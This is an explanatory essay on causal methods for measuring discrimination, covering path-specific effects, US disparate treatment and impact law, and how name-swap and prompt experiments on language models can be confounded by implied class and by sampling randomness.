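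A recanting witness does not make every path unmeasurable. With two mediators, one of which affects the other, there are four paths from gender to the interview. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) shows that the trouble is confined to the two that pass through the earlier mediator, here the break. Data can determine the direct effect, the effect through experience alone, and the combined effect of the two paths through the break. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) studies the effect through the later mediator alone. In the company's case, using a formula from Nabi and Shpitser, it is

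Σ E[Y | men, z, l, w] · (P(w | women, z, l) − P(w | men, z, l)) · P(l | men, z) · P(z)

where the sum runs over all ages z, breaks l and levels of experience w.

A variable can lie on both a permitted and a forbidden path without causing a problem. In the example of the woman of 30, experience lies on both, but the paths separate at gender itself, one going through being passed over and the other through education, so no variable has to take two values at once.

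Hidden common causes create a similar obstacle. Chiappa and Gillam describe a test that groups variables connected by hidden common causes. An effect cannot be computed if a chosen path from the protected attribute enters such a group at one variable and an excluded path enters it at another. For example, if unrecorded family connections influence both experience and the interview decision, those two variables form a group. The direct effect of gender then cannot be computed, but an effect that runs only through names may still be computable.

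### Ways around the problem

Okanović and colleagues cite a sufficient condition from Plečko and Bareinboim for computing the effects of unfair paths. The condition, backward closure, requires that if a variable is permitted, so is every direct cause of it that the protected attribute affects. An auditor who permits experience, for example, must also permit career breaks. Both then change together, so the auditor doesn't need to know how one person's two possible careers compare.

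Permitting both variables makes all 12 points of the gap count as fair, including the penalty that the auditor wanted to forbid, while forbidding both makes all 12 points unfair. An auditor who permits breaks only to obtain a number is answering a different question. Nabi and Shpitser similarly criticize an earlier proposal to delete paths from the diagram until the effect becomes computable, calling it "redefining success".

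Where backward closure fails, Okanović and colleagues assume that people keep their rank, meaning that those most inclined to take a career break if they were men would also be the most inclined if they were women. This assumption gives the first of the two cases above, an even split of 6 and 6. It seems plausible for career breaks, but no data could confirm it.

*PC-Fairness* (2019) instead computes the range of effects that the data allow. The method sorts people into types by how they would respond to each value of a cause. Here the types are people who would take a break whether they were women or men, only as women, only as men, or in neither case. It then considers every mix of types that fits the records. For the company, the forbidden penalty is between 2 and 6 points if the auditor changes experience first, and between 12 and 16 if the auditor changes the treatment of breaks first,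 so the auditor again needs to choose the order in advance.

Nabi and Shpitser suggest measuring a wider set of paths that includes the forbidden one. The two paths through the break together account for 12 points, which is an upper limit on the forbidden effect only if none of the added paths works in the opposite direction. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) redefines the path-specific effects so that they can be computed despite a recanting witness, but the new effects do not add up exactly to the total effect.

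All these difficulties disappear if a break lowers the outcome by the same number of points at every level of experience. The average then does not depend on which breaks go with which careers. This assumption may be a reasonable approximation for a simple scoring formula, but an auditor would have to check it.

### Business necessity in US law

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. One of the two doctrines courts use to apply it is disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Nabi and Shpitser quote a 1996 ruling in which a federal appeals court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same". They read this as describing the natural direct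 effect.

Disparate impact covers practices that look neutral but disadvantage one group. Yu and colleagues explain that the plaintiff must first show a disparity, often with the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that flags a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate. In the career-break example, the women's rate is 77% of the men's, so the rule would flag it. The employer can then respond that the disparity comes from job-related criteria consistent with business necessity.

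Even if that defence succeeds, the plaintiff can still win under the statute by identifying an alternative practice that has a smaller disparate impact and that the employer refuses to adopt. For example, a skills test might select equally good staff with a smaller gap than years of experience does. Dividing up the existing gap cannot reveal this, because the test is not part of the existing process.

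Plečko and Bareinboim place the two doctrines at the ends of a scale. At one end the law forbids only a direct effect, at the other it forbids any effect, and business necessity determines where a case falls between them. According to *Mind the Gap* (2024), disparate impact may also extend to spurious effects. An employer who rewards age might therefore have to justify that, even though gender does not cause age. The definitions that consider only causal paths from the protected attribute would miss this spurious effect.

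Each part of the gap can also contain both permitted and forbidden influences. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a lawsuit over the COMPAS predictions of reoffending, in which the judge allows the use of age, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, but not of gender or juvenile offences. Age and gender are both confounders here, so a single figure for the spurious part combines a permitted influence with a forbidden one. The analysts would have to separate each variable's contribution.

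Even when a variable is permitted, the disparity it produces can be too large. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) proposes that an effect outside the business necessity set should be zero, and that a permitted effect should be as large in the predictions as in the real outcome. For example, if women's shorter experience lowered their actual job performance by 3 points, a model that lowered their predicted performance by 6 points for it would exaggerate the permitted effect.

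The law also offers some help in deciding what counts as a proxy. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) discusses a proposal by the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz to treat proxy discrimination as a form of disparate impact in which a feature is predictive because of its link to the protected characteristic. Experience that makes people better at the job would not be a proxy in this sense, even if earlier discrimination had left some people with less of it.

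US federal enforcement of disparate impact liability has weakened since most of these papers appeared. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 instructed agencies to deprioritise such enforcement. The order did not repeal the disparate impact provisions that Congress added to Title VII in 1991, and applicants can still sue under them without the government's support.

### Who chooses the permitted paths?

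One objection is that someone must make a moral decision about which paths are unfair before doing the mathematics. The fair score for the woman of 30 depends on a label that the equations don't provide. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* acknowledges that a proxy is initially just a variable affected by the protected attribute that "we choose to label as a proxy". Nabi and Shpitser call the choice of paths a "domain specific issue". For example, a strength test may be reasonable for construction workers but not for accountants.

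The choice of unfair paths in published examples is open to dispute. Two analyses of the Adult income data, one by Nabi and Shpitser and one by Chiappa and Gillam, count the direct effect of gender and its effect through marital status as unfair. They do not remove the effects that pass through occupation and working hours but not through marital status. Someone who thinks that employers steer women into badly paid occupations would label these effects differently and would still find discrimination in the corrected predictions.

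The same issue arises in the Berkeley admissions case, where Chiappa and Gillam regard the effect of gender through choice of department as not unfair. Plečko and Bareinboim agree that the university may not have discriminated, but add that society may have created the wrong incentives for women choosing a department. One could therefore treat the path as fair when judging the university but unfair when judging society.

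Defenders of the causal approach answer that people make such choices anyway. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that causal models make explicit the assumptions behind intuitive notions of fairness. This seems right, because an auditor who compares only interview rates in effect counts every source of a gap as unfair, and one who adjusts for everything on the résumé counts every qualification as fair. Neither has to state that assumption, but an analyst who computes a path-specific effect must list the paths.

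But writing the choice down does not make it legitimate. Binkyte and colleagues want domain experts to classify the mediators, and in the imagined COMPAS case a judge does so. In practice, the analyst may work for the company under audit, which benefits when more paths are permitted. One safeguard would be to publish the results under several sets of labels, as with the scores of 63, 66 and 69 for the same woman. Some disagreements about the labels are factual and could be resolved by evidence about whether earlier employers really passed women over, but more data on applicants will not settle the moral question of whether a company should make up for what other employers did.

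## What changes when a language model makes the judgement?

The formulas so far apply to any decision-maker that turns gender, age and experience into a score. A language model receives only a text about the applicant, which an auditor can rewrite and submit again. This makes some causal questions much easier to answer, but the auditor can easily end up answering a different question from the one intended.

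### The population, the test and the network

Audits of language models involve three causal systems. The first is the population, where a person's gender affects the content of the text about them. Women in the invented company's pool have two years less experience than men of the same age, so their résumés list fewer years. The question for this system is why the scores of real men and women differ.

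In a test, an experimenter edits a prompt and records how the model's score changes. This measures the effect of the edit, not the effect of changing a person's gender, and the applicant need not be real.

Inside the network, the text produces activations, which produce the score. Researchers can replace activations to study which internal steps lead from the text to the score. Courts have found it hard to establish how even simpler programs reach their results. Binkyte and colleagues describe a New Jersey case about TrueAllele, a DNA-matching program, in which experts estimated that reverse engineering the program would take up to eight and a half years.

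The answers can differ. Suppose the invented company's scorer, which rewards only experience, is a language model. A name-swap test finds an average difference of zero, yet six points of the twelve-point gap between men and women come from experience the women would have had as men. The test result is correct, but it concerns only names. The test would also miss a penalty for having captained a women's football team, because changing the name leaves the team on the résumé. The model's activations might also differ for "Emily" and "Greg" in ways that never affect the score, so finding information about gender inside the model would not prove unfair treatment.

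A name-swap result is also hard to convert into a share of the real gap. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, point out that changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on the résumés of a typical group of white applicants need not produce the résumés of a typical group of Black applicants. There may be no real person with the edited résumé. The test still shows how the model responds to that résumé, but an auditor who wants to explain the company's gap also has to know how often such résumés arrive.

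### When the model sees only text

Let T be the whole text that the model receives and U the random numbers that the program uses to draw tokens. The score is then

Y = f(T, U)

where f is the model with its fixed parameters. Gender and age do not appear in this equation. If the random numbers have nothing to do with who is applying, then

P(y | x, t) = P(y | t)

for every text t that both men and women submit. A man and a woman who are both called Robin and send word-for-word the same application have the same chance of every score.

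Now use T as the mediator in the formula for the direct part of the gap. Every difference in that sum compares women and men with the same text, so every difference is zero. A person's unstated gender therefore has no direct effect once the whole text is held fixed, and the gap becomes

Σ E[Y | t] · (P(t | women) − P(t | men))

where the sum runs over all texts. It depends only on which texts the two groups submit and how the model scores each text.

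A model can discriminate by gender even when this direct effect is zero. Suppose the model deducts 20 points whenever a form contains the word "female". The direct effect of the applicant's own gender is still zero, because a man who ticked the wrong box would lose the same 20 points. If a court equated disparate treatment with this direct effect, it could never find disparate treatment by a model that reads only text. To detect the deduction, an auditor has to treat the gender stated in the text as the protected attribute X, not as a mediator.

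The equation holds only if T includes everything that reaches the model. T would have to include any photograph and any web page the program looks up. The equation would also fail if the company switched to a stricter model in June and most of the women applied after that, since gender would then be correlated with which model did the scoring. Audits of human employers rely on a similar assumption, which Mossé and colleagues describe as the résumé "screening off" all the applicant's other attributes. That assumption can fail, because an employer may have met the applicant or heard gossip. With a language model, the company can check the assumption against its logs.

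When the whole text is the mediator, the assumption that no hidden common cause links mediator and outcome holds by construction, because nothing can affect the score except through the text. The analyst can also compute the indirect part without modelling the texts, because it is the gap that remains after adjusting for age, with the men's ages as weights. The analyst still needs data on age and any other confounder.

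However, this single figure combines experience, names, hobbies and writing style. To separate them, analysts replace the text with summaries such as years of experience or name category, and a direct effect can then reappear.

Suppose an analyst codes names as male, female or neutral, and the neutral category contains only "Jordan" and "Taylor". On otherwise identical résumés the model gives Jordan 60 and Taylor 50. Of the men in this category, 80% are called Jordan and 20% Taylor. For the women it is the other way round. With the category held fixed, the averages are

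men: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58

women: 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 50 = 52

so the analyst reports a direct effect of −6. If the analyst records the actual names instead, the direct effect is zero and the six points become part of the indirect effect. The model, the applicants and their scores are the same in both analyses.

So when the mediators are summaries of a text, "direct" means "through parts of the text that the summaries leave out". The six points are a real disadvantage for women in this category, but they don't show that the model responded to gender apart from the names. Coarse measures of experience cause the same problem. If men with "at least five years" average nine years and women average seven, a model that rewards every year will seem to penalise women directly. Hidden common causes are a problem here too, because a well-connected family might help an applicant both gain experience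 and write a more polished résumé, and the analyst may not have coded the polish.

### Would this applicant have been interviewed as a man?

The random numbers U make no difference to averages if the auditor runs each prompt often enough, but they matter when someone asks about one applicant. Suppose a model deciding whether to interview a woman says "yes" 40% of the time with her own name on the résumé and 60% of the time with a man's name. It said "no" to her. Would it have said "yes" to the same résumé under a man's name?

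The program draws new random numbers each time it runs, so the answer might change even if the prompt does not. Running the edited prompt once therefore does not show what the model would have answered in the original run if the prompt had been different. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, explain that the probabilities alone do not determine that answer, because different ways of turning random numbers into tokens can produce the same probabilities but different counterfactuals.

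Suppose the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" under her own name if the number is below 0.4. She received a "no", so her number was 0.4 or more. The table shows three ways the program could answer under a man's name, each with a 60% chance of a "yes".

| Draw for the man's name | Chance that she would have received a "yes" |
|---|---|
| New number, "yes" below 0.6 | 60% |
| Same number, "yes" below 0.6 | 33% |
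| Same number, "yes" from 0.4 upwards | 100% |

In the second row, her "no" becomes a "yes" only if her number is between 0.4 and 0.6, a third of the numbers she could have had. In the third row, everyone who received a "yes" as a woman would have received a "no" as a man. This looks perverse, but no amount of data on the model's answers to either prompt could rule it out.

Chatzi and colleagues resolve this by specifying how the program draws each token. It adds an independent random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each candidate token's probability and picks the token with the largest sum. To generate a counterfactual, it reuses those random numbers after the edit. The original token then changes only if some other token has become more probable relative to it. For example, if the program drew "A" when the probabilities of "A" and "B" were 0.6 and 0.4, it must draw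 "A" again when they are 0.7 and 0.3. With two possible answers, this method gives the 33% in the second row.

The method needs the original random numbers, which Chatzi and colleagues recover by storing the state of the random number generator. For texts whose random numbers were not saved, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) presents an algorithm that draws values that could have produced the observed text and reuses them.

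In a test on invented census records, Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small open model, generate 114 people with an income above zero. They then changed each person's sex and regenerated what came after it in the record, using the same random numbers. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they became men. This happened both when the researchers let occupation and other attributes change, which gives the total effect, and when they held fixed everything else listed before income, which gives the direct effect. The original median incomes of men and women were identical, so comparing medians would have shown no difference. A direct effect is possible here because the record states the person's sex. Education came after income in the record, so it could not act as a mediator, whatever its role in real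 careers.

Reusing the random numbers to compute an individual counterfactual favours the original answer. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that it always raises the probability of the token first observed. In the interview example, a new run under a man's name gives "no" 40% of the time, but the tied run gives "no" 67% of the time. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge that whether such stability is appropriate depends on the application. If the applicant complained, the company could defend the 40% and 60% as facts about its model. The 33% chance of a different answer in the tied run would also depend on a choice about the sampler, which had nothing to do with her.

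Tied draws are less controversial as a way to save computation. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) compares two models by having both generate text with the same random numbers. In the interview example, the variance of the difference between the two answers is 0.48 with separate draws and 0.16 with tied draws, so an auditor needs only a third as many runs to estimate the 20-point average effect with the same precision.

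### Can anyone change only a person's race or gender?

All of this assumes that "the same applicant, but a man" means something. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) quotes the statistician Paul Holland, who denied this in 1986: "An attribute cannot be a cause in an experiment." For Holland, a cause is something that a person could have been exposed to or not, like a drug but unlike race. Timing is also a problem, because if the "treatment" happens at birth, then schooling, work and manner of speaking all come after it, and holding them fixed removes part of the effect.

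Others reply that an intervention can be impossible in practice and still make sense in theory. Kohler-Hausmann accepts this but objects on different grounds. She compares isolating the effect of race to isolating the effect of being Germany rather than Uruguay. One would have to strip away history, language and institutions, and nothing recognisable as Germany would remain. Race, in her view, is a system of social meanings, so one could not switch it like a separate trait and leave the rest of the person unchanged.

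Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, direct this argument at causal diagrams. A diagram assumes modularity, which means that any one causal mechanism can be changed without changing the others. Natural direct effects, which involve changing the company's treatment but not the applicants' experience, depend on this assumption. But some relations between variables are constitutive, meaning that one thing is part of what the other is. For example, August is part of what summer means in the northern hemisphere, not a cause of it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask what the effect of being Catholic would be if Catholicism had no Mass, no pope and no belief in the resurrection. An individual Catholic may skip Mass, but without Mass Catholicism would be a different religion. In the same way, they argue, the idea that mathematics is for men is part of what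 sex means socially, so an arrow from sex to choice of department misdescribes the relation.

Mossé and colleagues answer that causal models can handle this if they describe the world at two levels. A bird trained to peck at red objects will peck at a crimson one. Nobody can change the object's colour from red to blue without also changing its shade, yet the colour still causes the pecking. Race could similarly be a summary of many finer attributes, including names and schools, and an experimenter would then change race by changing some of them.

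An auditor must then decide which details to change. Changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university, may alter the race that a résumé suggests as much as changing "Greg" to "Jamal" does, but affect the outcome differently. Mossé and colleagues illustrate the choice with *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a US Supreme Court case about an employer who fired a gay man. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. An auditor faces the same choice when a man's cover letter mentions his husband. Changing only the applicant's name to a woman's produces the majority's comparison, and changing "husband" to "wife" as well produces the dissenters'.

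### Perceived race and gender

The best-known reply to Holland, Greiner and Rubin's *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011), proposes studying perceptions of a trait instead of the trait itself. The treatment is then applied to the decision-maker rather than the applicant, and an experimenter can vary what an employer believes about an applicant's race. This also makes the timing problem manageable. In *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner places the treatment at the moment when the decision-maker first perceives the trait, so whatever happened earlier, including the applicant's education, can be held fixed.

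Kohler-Hausmann points out that this approach leaves out every effect of race on the applicant before the encounter, and she quotes Greiner and Rubin's remark that much depends on "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". The approach also assumes that the perception is the same thing for every decision-maker and that it doesn't matter how the perception arose.

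Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, doubt that a perception of race can be separated from perceptions of everything else. For example, a prosecutor might read two files that show no earlier arrests, one for a Black defendant and one for a white defendant. If the prosecutor believes that Black people face a higher risk of arrest, the same record may seem surprisingly clean for the Black defendant and ordinary for the white defendant. They argue that whether the two defendants should then be treated the same is a moral question that cannot be answered by an experiment with such files.

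### How far the reply carries over to a language model

Comparing decisions on the same résumé under two names works better in some respects for a model than for people. An employer who received both versions would notice. Language models are stateless, as Chatzi and colleagues put it, so they keep nothing from one prompt to the next unless other software feeds it back in. An auditor can therefore give both versions to the same model and estimate the probabilities of its decisions on each as precisely as the budget allows. This advantage disappears if the company puts ten applicants into one prompt and asks for a ranking, because changing one name may then alter everyone's position.

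The position of the name plays a role similar to the moment of first perception, which a model does not obviously have. In GPT-style models, the activations for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. A name at the top of a résumé can therefore change how the model processes every line below, including the work history that the auditor meant to hold fixed, much as the prosecutor could read the same clean record in two ways. A name at the bottom cannot affect the activations of the lines above it, so comparing the two layouts would give some indication of how much of the effect depends on the name changing how the model processes the other lines. Moving the name may also have effects of its own.

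The word "perceived" is harder to apply to a language model. The auditor controls a string of characters, and "perceived" adds the claim that the model converts the string into something like a belief about gender and acts on it. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, recommend breaking race into elements and studying, among other things, the effect of exposure to a racial cue. "Exposure to a cue" describes a prompt experiment more accurately, since a name may signal things besides race or gender.

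An auditor can at least partly test whether the stronger claim is justified. If changing the name, the pronouns and the stated gender each lowered the score by about two points, "gender as the model reads it" would be a useful summary of the three edits. If the effects were instead 0, −1 and −8 points, their average of −3 would describe none of them, and the auditor should report each edit separately. Mossé and colleagues call the underlying requirement causal consistency, meaning that different ways of making the same high-level change should have nearly the same effect.

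The auditor also needs to test edits that ought not to affect the model's judgement. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) reports an experiment in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that GPT models had seemed to show. If changing the bullet style moves a score by two points, a two-point change after swapping a name is weak evidence of a gender effect.

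Even a consistent effect is a finding about the test, not about the population. Greiner and Rubin's reply gives a clear meaning to the claim that a female name lowers a score, but not to the claim that women have two years less experience because they are women. Anyone who uses the second claim to decompose a real gender gap still has to answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection to treating gender as a separate cause.

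Their point about equal treatment also applies to the test itself. Several recent models give higher scores to résumés with female names than to otherwise identical ones with male names. An auditor who thinks identical résumés deserve identical scores will regard this as bias against men. Someone who believes women have to be more capable than men to build the same record may consider it fair, and repeating the test on more résumés would not show which of them is right.

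## How can the wording of a prompt confound a fairness test?

A prompt never describes an applicant completely. When an auditor changes only the name on a résumé from "Emily" to "Latoya", the model may treat the two applicants as coming from different kinds of families or neighbourhoods, because such details tended to go with the names in its training text. A difference in scores may therefore come from background details that the prompt doesn't mention.

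When researchers ask a model to supply details that a prompt leaves out, they can see those details change with the person's demographic group. In the experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote résumés for named applicants and made the women younger than the men. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had models supply a person's social class. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) answered "lower-class" for 12% of Black people, 4% of white people and nobody in the other groups. If a model returns only a score, the auditor cannot see whether these details changed.

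### An experiment with grocery prices

The clearest demonstration comes from market research. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2025) tested whether a language model could stand in for shoppers in a pricing experiment. They chose 40 grocery and household products from Walmart's website and gave each one 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price. They ran GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, 50 times for each product and price, prompting it to act as a customer who sees the product in a shop at that price.

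The researchers first had the model fill in blanks about the situation. They chose the stated price themselves, so it carried no information about anything else. Yet when they raised it, the model also gave higher values for the price the customer had paid last time, the price of a competing brand and the number of days until the product expired.

They then asked whether the customer would buy the product, and put the same question to 1,000 Americans in a survey, excluding nine who failed attention checks. Respondents bought less as the price rose. The model's purchases rose at first and then fell, forming an inverted U, even when the researchers left out the price of zero. Perhaps a very low price implied that the product was about to expire and that the competing brand was cheap too. The experiment shows that the unstated details changed with the price and that the model's demand curve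 was wrong, but not that those changes fully explain the error.

For example, suppose that raising a product's price by a dollar lowers the chance of a purchase by 10 percentage points if nothing else changes, and that raising the competing brand's price by a dollar increases it by 9 points. If the model's responses reflect a competing price that rises by 80 cents for every dollar added to the stated price, simulated demand falls by only 10 − 0.8 × 9 = 2.8 points per dollar instead of 10.

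### Seeing a price and setting it

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to ambiguous prompts. In their definition, a way of writing prompts is ambiguous if two questions with different correct answers lead to the same prompt. A prompt that states a price of $5 and asks whether the customer buys could stand for either of these:

P(purchase | price = 5)

P(purchase | do(price = 5))

The first question concerns shops where the product happens to cost $5, so the price is a clue to the kind of shop and the state of the product. In the second, an experimenter sets the price to $5, so it gives no information about either. Gui and Toubia prove that no model can answer both questions correctly from one prompt, because the same prompt produces the same answer and the correct answers differ.

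Better models therefore cannot remove the ambiguity, but the theorem does not determine which of the two questions a model will answer. Gui and Toubia think it plausible that models lean towards the first because most of their training data is observational. A later model might lean towards the second, which would make its answers right for experiments but wrong for ordinary shops.

### Two remedies

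One remedy is to state more details in the prompt. Gui and Toubia gave the simulated customers ages, incomes and other characteristics, which improved the demand curve but did not fully correct it. For Coca-Cola, they also stated the price of a competing brand, $8.26. The simulated customers then bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than that and never when it cost more, whereas real shoppers often don't notice the competing price.

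The same thing happened more gradually in a comparison with a second group of survey respondents. The error here is the average absolute difference between the simulated and actual shares of people who buy, across all products and prices. It was 0.225 with 14 demographic variables in the prompt. Adding a score for how easily the person spends money reduced it to 0.097, but it rose back to about 0.2 as the researchers added further traits, such as financial literacy and attitudes to the environment. Statistical adjustment in a study of people does not have this side effect, because the analyst adjusts after the people have made their decisions.

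The other remedy is to disclose the experimental design. The new prompt explained that a survey drew the price at random from a given range and that the customer did not know this. Without extra training, GPT-4o mini's error fell from 0.532 to 0.397. The other OpenAI models compared, up to GPT-4.1, also improved, by between 1% and over 60%.

An error of 0.397 is still large, since always answering 50% would give an error of at most 0.5. Further training on the survey data reduced the error much more, to 0.134 without disclosure and to 0.113 with disclosure in both training and testing. The comparison of prompts also changed two things at once. The original prompt cast the model as a customer, while the new one cast it as an expert who predicts what customers do, so some of the improvement may come from the change of role.

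### From prices to people

All of this evidence concerns demand for groceries, so it applies to fairness only by analogy. The auditor sets an applicant's name, much as a researcher sets the stated price, and the model may fill in the applicant's social class, much as it may fill in the competing price.

The mechanism carries over well to fairness tests, but the two experiments have different purposes. Gui and Toubia wanted the model to imitate people, so a wrong demand curve was an error. An auditor wants to know what the model does. If it marks Latoya down because her name suggests a poor family, it will do the same to a real applicant named Latoya. The audit therefore estimates the effect of the name correctly, but that effect may not be the effect of race.

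Survey researchers face the same difficulty with human respondents. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, state the condition that an experiment has to meet. For a change of name it is

Bᵢ(Emily) = Bᵢ(Latoya) for every respondent i

where Bᵢ stands for the respondent's beliefs about the background features that the researcher means to hold fixed. If these beliefs change with the name, the difference between the two versions no longer measures the effect of the one belief the researcher is interested in.

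A researcher can test part of this condition by asking respondents about the background. Dafoe and colleagues surveyed 3,080 Americans about using force against a country that was developing nuclear weapons. In the simplest version of the story, calling the country a democracy changed respondents' beliefs about all ten background features in the survey, including how rich the country had been ten years earlier and whether most of its people had been Christian. Stating some features in the story reduced the differences in beliefs about those features and closely related ones, but hardly affected the other differences.

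A third version worked better. It described a fragile democracy in which an officer had shot at the president, and where the bullet hit determined whether the country remained a democracy. Because chance decided this, respondents could infer much less about the country's past from whether it was a democracy. All three versions still led to the same conclusion, that Americans are less willing to attack a democracy. A result can therefore be correct even when information equivalence fails, although the failure is a reason to doubt it.

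Dafoe and colleagues also repeated an earlier experiment in which Americans judged a welfare applicant with a name such as Emily or Latoya. Including an assessment of the applicant as a worker removed some of the differences in what people assumed about her, but they still made different assumptions, depending on her name, about whether she had grown up poor and would soon have another child.

It's hard to see how a prompt could use random assignment to separate the effect of race from that of class. A prompt could explain that a computer had replaced all the applicants' names at random. "Latoya" would then reveal nothing about the applicant's class, but it would reveal nothing about her race either.

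### What a name gives away

In the best-known name experiment, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were inferring social class from the names.

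Names that signal race can also signal social class. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) showed participants names that Black mothers had given their children. Participants were less likely to perceive a name as Black if it was more common among highly educated mothers, such as Jalen or Nia, than if it was more common among less educated mothers, such as DaShawn or Tanisha. A researcher who picks the names that signal race most clearly will therefore tend to pick names that also signal less education. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) bases the conclusion in its title on five studies with more than 11,000 participants in total. Names can also hint at age and region, because their popularity varies over time and between places.

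Language models pick up some of these signals. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) asked four models and ten volunteers what 30 full names suggested to them. Models and people recognised the intended race every time. The volunteers judged the name lower-status in 56% of their ratings of Black names and in none of their ratings of white names. One model judged 93% of the Black names lower-status and another judged none of them so, which means an auditor cannot assume that a name signals the same things to every model. In 95% of their ratings of Hispanic names, the volunteers assumed the person was born abroad, so the researchers do not interpret any result for those names as an effect of race.

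Auditors often use many names per group so that no single name decides the result. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of how models summarise résumés, uses 320 first names, 40 for each combination of race and gender. It gives men and women of the same racial group the same surnames, so surnames cannot confound the comparison by gender.

Using more names does not remove a confound if the whole pool is skewed. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), an audit of housing recommendations, took its first names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's list and checked them against data on mothers' education. In one racial group, 11 of the 18 names fell in the highest education band, compared with none of the 14 in the other. Drawing names at random from these two lists would average out the quirks of individual names but preserve the class difference between the groups.

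For implied class to distort the result, the name has to change the class the model infers, and that class has to change the score. Asking the model what class a name suggests tests only the first step. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) argues that a model's link between a surname and elite universities does not by itself show that the model will favour that surname in a later decision. An auditor can test the second step by keeping the name fixed and varying a stated detail about the applicant's background. If the score doesn't change, implied class is probably not the explanation.

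### Is implied class a confounder or a mediator?

The answer depends on what the auditor wants to know. Suppose a model takes 2 points off a score when the name reads as Black and 6 points off when it reads as working-class. In the auditor's pool, 90% of the Black names and 10% of the white names read as working-class. The average difference between the two sets of names is

−2 − 6 × (0.9 − 0.1) = −6.8

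The effect of these names on the score is −6.8. Implied class is a mediator here because the name causes it, so an auditor measuring this effect should not adjust for class.

Another auditor may ask whether the model treats Black and white applicants of the same class differently. For this question, the answer is −2 and implied class is a confounder, because the name signals both race and class. In the test, the two vary together even though neither causes the other. This auditor has to use names that suggest the same class, or state the class in the prompt.

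A third auditor may ask how much being Black disadvantages applicants in this society, including through the effects of past discrimination on their families. Class is again a mediator, but its contribution now depends on how much race affects class in the population. If discrimination has made Black applicants 15 percentage points more likely to come from a working-class family, and their applications reveal it, the total effect is −2 − 6 × 0.15 = −2.9. The name pool, with its class difference of 80 percentage points, would greatly exaggerate this effect. Distinctive names are also less common than audits might suggest. Gaddis reports that only 18.9% of Black children born in New York state between 1994 and 2012 had a name that was more common among Black than white mothers.

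Holding class fixed can widen a gap instead of shrinking it. Morla and colleagues found small but consistent differences in four combinations of model and prompt, all in hiring, and white men's names scored lowest in each. Raters hardly ever read those names as lower-status. If the models also marked applicants down for low status, a comparison at equal status would put white men even further behind.

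In *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) propose giving some respondents information about the mediator and withholding it from others. An auditor could leave class out of half the prompts and state the same class for everyone in the other half. In the example, the difference between Black and white names would be −6.8 points in the first half and −2 in the second, so fixing class would shrink the difference by 4.8 points.

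Stating the applicants' class works only if it replaces whatever class the name implied and changes nothing else. The welfare experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since people still filled in details that the description left open. The Coca-Cola result is less of a threat than it may seem, because a model that gives too much weight to stated class will do so for both applicants, and the excess cancels if their class is the same. The result would be a problem if attention to class also made the model give less weight to the name.

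### Separating one feature of a text from the rest

Other confounders appear in the text of the résumé. Suppose an auditor has only the company's past résumés and scores, and wants to know how mentioning a women's football team affects an applicant's score. The model subtracts 3 points for the team and adds 10 for a leadership role. Of the résumés that mention the team, 80% list a leadership role, compared with 40% of the others. Résumés that mention the team therefore score one point higher on average, because −3 + 10 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 1.

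Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, would call the +1 a natural effect, since it includes whatever usually accompanies the feature. The −3 is the isolated effect, for which the rest of the text has the same distribution with and without the feature:

isolated effect = Σ (E[Y | a = 1, r] − E[Y | a = 0, r]) · P*(r)

Here a is 1 if the text has the feature, r is the rest of the text and P* is the chosen distribution. An earlier paper, *Text-Transport* (2023), favors natural effects because some features rarely occur alone. For example, optimism nearly always comes with positive emotion, so the effect of optimism alone is hard to interpret. The isolated effect does make sense for the football team, and an auditor who measured only the natural effect would miss the penalty.

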